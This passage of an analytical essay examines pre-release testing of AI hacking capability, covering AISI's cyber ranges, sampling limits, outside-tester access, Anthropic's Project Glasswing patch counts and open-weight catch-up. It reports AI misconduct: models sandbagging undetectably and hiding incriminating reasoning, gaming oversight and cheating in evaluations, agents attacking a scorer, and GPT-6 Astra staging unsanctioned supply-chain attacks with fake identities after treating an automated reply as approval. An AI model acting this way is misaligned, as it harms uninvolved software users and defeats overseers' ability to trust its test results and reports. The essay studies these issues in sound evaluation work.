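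With numbers like these, even a threefold disagreement about the losses from delay moves the date by only two weeks. The larger dispute is over whether the benefit of waiting really falls so quickly. The benefit from testing probably does, but if defenders spend the delay repairing software, each week may help nearly as much as the last, and waiting for months could make sense. When the essay appeared, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for four months without releasing it publicly. The essay's author thought that was too long, judging that the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. Someone more worried about ordinary break-ins at hospitals could accept that estimate and still favor the four-month wait.

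Saxe would put *c* high, since defenders were losing before AI arrived, and *S* low, since attackers could already get in. Nobody has measured either. Developers could make *q* easier to estimate by publishing the date of each serious finding during a delay, so that outsiders could see whether any came in the last few weeks.

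## Whether tests before release find what matters

Delaying a release for testing is worthwhile only if testers, given enough time, find the dangerous capabilities a model has. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from AISI's cyber ranges, because AISI has run the same kind of test on one model after another.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded three times in ten tries (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came next, with 2 of 10 (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control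 system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

Both networks were small and undefended, so AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security architecture.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions on a company's Windows machines. Each forest has its own administrators, so an attacker who takes over one shouldn't automatically gain control of another. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network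 signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software monitors individual machines for attacks.

Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for the company's domains. AISI told the models to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain and gave them no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

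| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some also contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it.

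The two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling this "original and experimental security research", which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. When a model makes its own tools, it is harder for critics to object, as they could to Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, that the hackers used familiar tools that defenders already knew how to detect.

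### How far Zero Energy is from a real company

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use, because the models' cyber safeguards were off. The range also differed from a real network, mostly in ways that made it easier to attack.

The most awkward difference came from a misconfigured router. AISI had meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first and work inwards, but the router let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach the protected services and the servers that check logins. They still had no passwords, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. What a model can do from a foothold still matters, because real attackers often get one by tricking an employee or stealing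 a password. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately in the next version.

The network's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or responded to them. A security team might well notice something experimenting on its servers for 15 hours. AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines. One of these, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets, which attackers use to move from one machine to another. The machines also lacked any patches from September 2026 onwards, though plenty of real companies are further behind.

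The range's small size could help or hinder an attacker. It has no cloud services, employees or forgotten old servers, so a model has less to search but also fewer careless mistakes to exploit.

AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the models, a bigger budget or guidance from a human expert could improve their performance, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

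Another outsider's results give a sense of proportion. Irregular, the security firm, tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra beat AISI's hardest range in every completed run but failed every challenge at Irregular's top level. Someone who read only one of the two reports could get a very different idea of what Astra can do from someone who read only the other. Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

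### Found before launch, published after it

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI published the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra. These dates don't establish that AISI discovered the capability after the public already had it.

That is wrong for GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the system card on 17 November and rated the model Critical for hacking. AISI says its own results support that rating.

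It is less clear how much the test changed, but it probably confirmed OpenAI's plans more than it shaped them. Thesis9 recounts that OpenAI told The Guardian it launched the model, after AISI's test, with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. But OpenAI had already rated the previous Astra Critical in September and would have expected its successor to rate at least as high. The test also ended only four days before the card appeared.

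OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, probably before AISI's best test, the Zero Energy range, was ready. AISI built its harder ranges after the April result, and Zero Energy took five months. OpenAI knew from its own tests that the model was dangerous, so the danger wasn't missed. But if the company had been wrong, AISI's test would have come too late to correct it before launch. An outside tester needs a hard enough test ready when the model arrives, and models now improve faster than AISI can build ranges.

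### Too little effort

Zero Energy shows how much good elicitation depends on giving the model enough time. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took 42.6 hours or longer, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have missed most of the successes.

AISI accepts this problem in one of its own tests so that it can compare models over time. It estimates how long a human expert would take to do each of a set of narrow hacking tasks. It uses these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete 80% of the time. Each attempt can use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many.

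AISI says the cap understates what models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. On its earlier ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought more would still have improved performance. The capped score is useful for tracking progress, but a developer shouldn't use it to decide whether a model is safe to release.

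The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

### Too few attempts

Even with good tools and plenty of time, a model may succeed only occasionally. The arithmetic is the same as for rare misbehaviour in conversations. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* fail is

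(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts has about an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of failing 12 times in a row, so testers who ran it 12 times would probably report that it couldn't do the task. With 500 attempts, an attacker would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if *p* is 1% | Chance of a success if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
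| 12 | 11% | 46% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

By the same formula, a model with a 22% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row. So 12 straight failures are good evidence against success rates above 22%, but they can't rule out a rate of 10%, which would be more than enough for a criminal.

Small samples also make models hard to compare. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones twice in ten attempts in one AISI report and three times in ten in a later one. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed it three times and the newer version six times, but a model with a steady 45% success rate could easily produce both results. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

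More attempts would cost surprisingly little in computing. 300 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168, assuming that failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. Time is the harder constraint, because 300 runs at 15.4 hours each take 4,620 hours. AISI would need about 48 copies of the network running at once to finish in four days.

The formula overestimates the danger in some situations. Attempts by the same model aren't fully independent, because a model that lacks essential knowledge may fail 500 times for the same reason. An attacker also can't keep retrying against one company, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders. But someone looking for a flaw in a browser can work on a private copy, where failures only use up computing time. Rare successes therefore matter most in the search for zero-days, so testers need the most attempts to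 rule out that skill.

### Worn-out tests

AISI's narrow tasks have become too easy for the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and the newest models in the May 2026 analysis solved nearly all of them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. AISI couldn't say whether progress had sped up again, partly because the models had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure.

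The puzzles AISI started with had other weaknesses. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from public hacking competitions to its own ranges because the competition tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real attacker has to get past. The ranges are now becoming less useful as well. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. It can still separate strong models by time and cost, as the fall from 42.6 to 15.4 hours shows, but not by whether they succeed.

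Old tests may also be contaminated. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but 39.0% on OpenAI's newer set, which used flaws from the previous three months. Contamination may explain some of that gap, but the newer flaws could also be harder. Either way, a developer that relied on the perfect score would know that Astra was good at attacking browsers, but not how good, or how much better the next model was.

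Testers can avoid contamination by using unpublished flaws. They put the cost of a zero-day at $50,000 to $100,000, so a set the size of ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws, would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million. The set would also lose much of its value once the software makers fixed the flaws and published the details, as responsible testers should want them to.

### Models that recognise a test

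A model may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. One sign is that it reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming". If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer are an extreme example.

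A model could undermine capability tests by deliberately underperforming, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when the company instructed it to evade monitoring. The finding shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted.

Reading the model's written reasoning has become a less reliable check. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of these limits and warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

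Test awareness is a smaller problem when a model succeeds, because a model can deliberately fail to break into a network but can't fake recovering an administrator's password hash. It can still get a correct answer by cheating, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how a model succeeded before they count a success. This check mattered on Zero Energy, where a faulty router meant the models could bypass the outer machines.

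### What outside testers lack

Several of these problems are worse for outsiders, who usually have less time and access than the developer's staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published reports from companies and testers and found that outsiders typically get days rather than weeks. For example, Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's four days on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra seem to fit this pattern.

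Longer access lets testers design tests for the particular model, fix errors and run everything again. AISI, for instance, might have repaired the router and repeated the attack from outside. Charnock and colleagues describe access before release ranging from none, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. The longest periods take more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

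Outsiders also usually see only the model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets testers retrain it. The researchers combine these with different amounts of information about the model, such as its training data and the developer's own test results, to propose three access levels:

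| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The proposal is meant to fill a gap in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't explain what that involves. Charnock and colleagues believe that their three levels correspond to the code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

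Deeper access could help with some of the ways that tests miss capabilities. If testers can see the model's probabilities, they may notice that it gives the right next step a small chance, without running hundreds of attempts until it takes that step. If they can retrain the model, they may bring out a skill that it is hiding. Other improvements need only black-box access. Testers can run more attempts if usage limits aren't tight, and they can measure capability with the safeguards off if the developer supplies a suitable version of the model, as OpenAI does for AISI.

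Deeper access carries risks for companies besides leaked secrets. Testers could use an unprotected version of a model to carry out an attack, and those who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms. They also argue that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often agree to outside tests that no law requires. That argument is weak for AL3 because companies have mostly volunteered for limited tests, which doesn't show that they would find white-box access worthwhile.

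### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Zero Energy tested the most that models could do when AISI told them to attack. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI also studied whether the model would attack something without being asked.

In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked Astra only to complete a hacking evaluation. Other AI models simulated everything it encountered, so its actions had no effect on real systems. AISI also turned off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks, to see what Astra would attempt without them.

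GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. The targets were simulated open-source projects outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which was run on a smaller set of tests, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes a typical run, in which Astra chose an outside project, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities to submit the code for human review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust, or had other fake accounts post supportive comments.

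Astra often requested permission. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. It justified attacks on the grounds that they would do no harm, that no rule forbade them or that it had no other option.

Clearer instructions cut full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour. AISI's new wording made it plainer to Astra that anything not listed was out of scope. The remaining rate is about 8%, so an operator who ran 1,000 agents in situations like these could expect about 80 attacks. The rate should be much lower in most ordinary tasks, which are nothing like these scenarios.

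The study seems to contradict OpenAI's claim in its system card that Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI's simulation covered everyday programming, while AISI put the model in hacking tests where an attack on an outsider looked useful. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, so part of the gap may reflect skill rather than a tendency to attack, since a weaker model might start an attack and fail to finish it.

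Astra may also have attacked because it realised that the projects weren't real. AISI named this as the main limitation and thought it might explain some of the behaviour. If so, the simulation would exaggerate the danger. However, in the July incident at AISI, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. That agent didn't run on Astra, but the incident makes it harder to dismiss the simulated attacks as a product of the simulation.

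Testing what a model can do requires different methods from testing what it tends to do. To measure ability, testers should push the model as hard as they can, and one genuine success is enough to show that the ability exists. To measure a tendency, they need to record how often the behaviour occurs under realistic conditions, because pushing the model would change the behaviour. If a model is able to hack, its developer has to worry about malicious users and can limit who gets the full version. If it tends to attack without being asked, even an honest customer could cause harm with it, so clearer instructions and monitoring will help but vetting customers won't.

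### What a positive and a negative result justify

A success in a capability test is strong evidence if testers have ruled out cheating. After Zero Energy, it is unreasonable to doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network of that kind from a foothold inside it. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate on that network is probably above 78%. These results justify restricting the model's hacking functions, guarding its files more closely and warning defenders. They don't show that it could take over every company's network, avoid a security team or carry out such an attack for an ordinary subscriber.

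A failed test shows only that a particular version of the model didn't succeed in a certain number of attempts with certain tools and a certain budget. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its model can write a certain attack in 1% of attempts or not at all. After 12 failures, the developer should still put the chance that the model has the skill at 47%. After 500 failures, it should be below 1%, if the attempts are independent and the model isn't holding back.

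A later version of a model can also pass a test that an earlier version failed. The newer version of Mythos Preview, which was not a new release, completed a cyber range that no model had completed before. A developer that tests an early version and launches a later one may be relying on an outdated result.

Failing one test also doesn't mean a model is harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but in July it was one of the models that went beyond the limits of another AISI test.

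AISI also records how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes, which helps show how reassuring a failure is. A model that stops at step 3 despite a generous budget is probably far from completing the attack, while one that reaches step 30 may need only a little more time. A developer that wants to rely on a failure can check whether it was mostly due to the budget by raising the budget several times over and seeing whether the model gets further.

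## Whether an early warning is used before attackers catch up

When testers find a dangerous capability, defenders gain time, but they are safer only if they use that time to fix flaws. The best-documented attempt to do this is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The company has published running counts of the flaws its models found and how many the software's owners fixed, and outside analysts have checked some of the figures.

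### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the model's hacking ability and its decision to keep the model from the public. It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The founding partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which make widely used operating systems and browsers, along with chip, cloud and security companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations got access. Just Security reports that Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

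The restriction on access failed on the first day. Members of a group on Discord, a chat service, told Bloomberg that they got into the model on 7 April, according to Tech Brew (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly still had no access two weeks later. Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was hosted, using information that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. But a criminal with the same access could have started on the same day as the defenders, making the head start in the exposure formula zero.

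By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said at the time that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

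Those two statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, since the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says Fable 5 blocks "dual-use" hacking work, which includes a lot of what defenders do. In effect, the company gave up some precision. Trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and longer for its hacking skills.

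### How big the jump was

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence two days after Fable 5 came out. It distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, because a model can be much better at one than the other.

For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, which Epoch attributed partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

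The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering the public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also just received a great deal of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much computing. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than earlier tools. Epoch suspects that the model's practical advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

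How people organise the search also makes a large difference to how many flaws it finds. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with the models Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws, while agents that coordinated and shared information found 266 but used more computing power.

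XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview, judged it excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them, almost the reverse of Epoch's conclusion. Both could be right, because XBOW specialises in attacks on websites, while several of the benchmarks that moved Epoch's index most involve browsers, operating systems and whole networks. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, told Insurance Journal in *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model was "a real technical advance" but that the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about its use in the field.

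If Epoch is right, the restriction made sense because of the exploits, but defenders didn't need Mythos Preview to start searching for flaws. The warning and the money may have helped them as much as the model did. In May, Anthropic reported that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software. On 2 November it showed these totals:

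| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, mostly unchecked | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and fewer than 2% of all the candidates. The count of 629 fixes overstates how well users are protected, because it includes every fix that maintainers have published, whether or not anyone has installed it.

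By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14%. Anthropic said it was still early in the usual 90-day period for a fix and that it expected many more patches soon. In November, more than five months later, the share was no higher. The comparison is rough, since the May figure leaves out minor flaws and many of the reports in the November total were recent, but it gives little support to Anthropic's expectation.

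*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, is more pessimistic, counting only 217 fixes, only 15 of them new since September. Its author, Patrick Garrity, took these numbers from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Over roughly the same period, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) to 629. The ledger is probably incomplete, because Garrity had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. I would use the 629, but Anthropic ought to explain why the ledger and dashboard differ.

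Both counts cover open-source software and leave out most of the Glasswing partners' work on their own code. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

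The partners appear to have fixed many flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic chose these examples, but the head start probably did protect the partners' products considerably. So far, it has done very little to protect the open-source projects Anthropic scanned.

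### Why the repairs are slow

Anthropic pays six outside firms to check what its models find. A reviewer has to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. If all this work had started in April, the reviewers would have checked about 30 findings a day. At that pace, they would need another two and a half years to get through the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody had checked or reported by November.

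Adding reviewers wouldn't be enough. Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws were still waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after an outside check, though some of the other flaws were duplicates or may have reached maintainers another way.

The company has responded by letting maintainers do more of the checking. It sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside review, and in October it launched a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes what happened at curl, whose maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could follow, Stenberg had to work through 19 that weren't vulnerabilities, while 6 led to minor improvements and 9 still awaited a verdict.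 Other projects may get more useful reports, because curl has few easy flaws left.

This can be consistent with the dashboard's 94.2% rate of true positives. That rate covers only findings that outside firms checked, and it counts real bugs that somebody had already reported, as well as bugs that maintainers decide not to fix because an attacker is unlikely to reach them. The share of reports that call for a new repair, which is what a maintainer wants to know, is lower.

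Maintainers also can't rely much on the model's severity ratings to decide what is urgent. In Garrity's comparison of findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. A label that applies to nine findings out of ten doesn't help a volunteer decide where to start, even if Epoch is right that judging severity is one of Mythos Preview's strengths compared with earlier models.

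Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and several told Anthropic in May that they had no spare capacity. Some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 had been patched by then, so the average presumably left out all the slow cases. The companies that patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks had paid staff fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade outside maintainers to do it.

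Models can write patches too, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview for this. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for using Claude on open-source security, including patching. But the scarcest resource is the attention of people who know the code well enough to approve a change.

Delay is also risky because other people keep finding the same flaws as Anthropic, and attackers may be finding them too. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings in the ledger as duplicates, and in September Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

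Someone still has to install the patch, and some old systems will never get one. As with the PHP flaws, owners may not know which of their devices contain the faulty code. For these systems, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on a particular patch, such as stricter default settings, a second login step and good logs. A small hospital could turn on a second login step within a month, but it probably couldn't replace an old, unsupported scanner.

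### How soon others caught up

In mid-May, five weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. OpenAI gave the model to vetted defenders, so it didn't end their head start over attackers, but it showed that Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short.

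An open-weight model of the same strength would end the head start, because anyone could run it without a filter. The strongest candidate that summer was Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Forkast (2026), Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, four days after CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment and 111 days after the Glasswing announcement.

The assessment compared Kimi K3 with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. The Decoder gives the exact ExploitBench scores:

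| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

On ExploitBench, the leading American models were able to run arbitrary code through an average of 20 of the 41 browser flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. The institutes called their results preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

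The length of the head start depended on the kind of attack. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. The head start lasted less than four months for that kind of attack, but had not ended by late July for full browser exploits.

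The Glasswing partners benefited most from this timing. They make browsers and operating systems, whose defenders still had time. Attackers could download some help against small, weakly defended networks earlier, and those networks mostly belong to organisations outside the programme.

Four days' notice was also too short for most defenders to fix anything. They learned from the assessment how far behind Kimi K3 was, but the useful warning about this kind of model came in April.

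Cheaper models are improving as well. Johnson reports that XBOW tested what it calls the middle class of models, including GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Six months earlier, such models lost track of moderately complex tasks, but now they can mostly finish them. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says users can give these models more time because they are cheap, and that they then sometimes "leapfrog the big frontier model". An attacker therefore doesn't need to wait for an open model that equals Mythos Preview. A much worse model may be enough if it is cheap to run repeatedly and failed attempts have few consequences.

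In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to reach the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months. AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, which would give defenders less time. Moonshot's next model suggests that AISI's estimate was closer.

### Removing the skill, or shelving the model

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The weights became public on 4 November (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

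Removing the material raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. Removal also has an advantage over refusals, which users can train away, because users can't unlock a skill the model never learned. But the drop in performance was tiny compared with the improvement from one model to the next. A model that is very good at programming can presumably work out much of hacking without having read about it. Zhang also notes that people who download a model can train harmful abilities into it, so a determined group could put some of the missing material back.

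OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Because the problem was how the model tended to behave rather than a new hacking skill, defenders had nothing to patch, and OpenAI could deal with it by withholding the model.

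The decision also inconvenienced customers fairly little. They waited a few weeks for a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. A developer can make that choice more easily when a replacement is nearly ready. It would be much harder for a company that had spent its whole budget on one model or had already published the weights.

### Who waits for access

Just Security criticises Glasswing for favouring large, mostly American organisations. Schools, hospitals and utilities outside the programme still had the same old software, and European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their security. The White House reportedly resisted one plan to add 70 organisations. Just Security expects many excluded organisations to move to cloud services run by the companies with early access. That might make them safer, but it would leave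 a few companies responsible for much of the world's security.

Anthropic can reply that a small group of software makers protects everyone who uses their products. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. I find this convincing for browsers and operating systems, because a hospital gains more from a repaired browser than from access to a model it has no staff to use. The argument doesn't apply to organisations that write their own software or whose suppliers weren't in the programme.

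OpenAI answers the objection partly by restricting functions instead of whole models. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which Just Security describes as parallel to Glasswing, gives vetted defenders capabilities that the public doesn't get. An organisation outside the programme could still use the public version of Astra to repair its own code, but might run into refusals when trying to prove that a flaw was real.

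A developer can also share what a model finds without giving direct access to the model. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes, but they can't ask it to write an exploit. It is also working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

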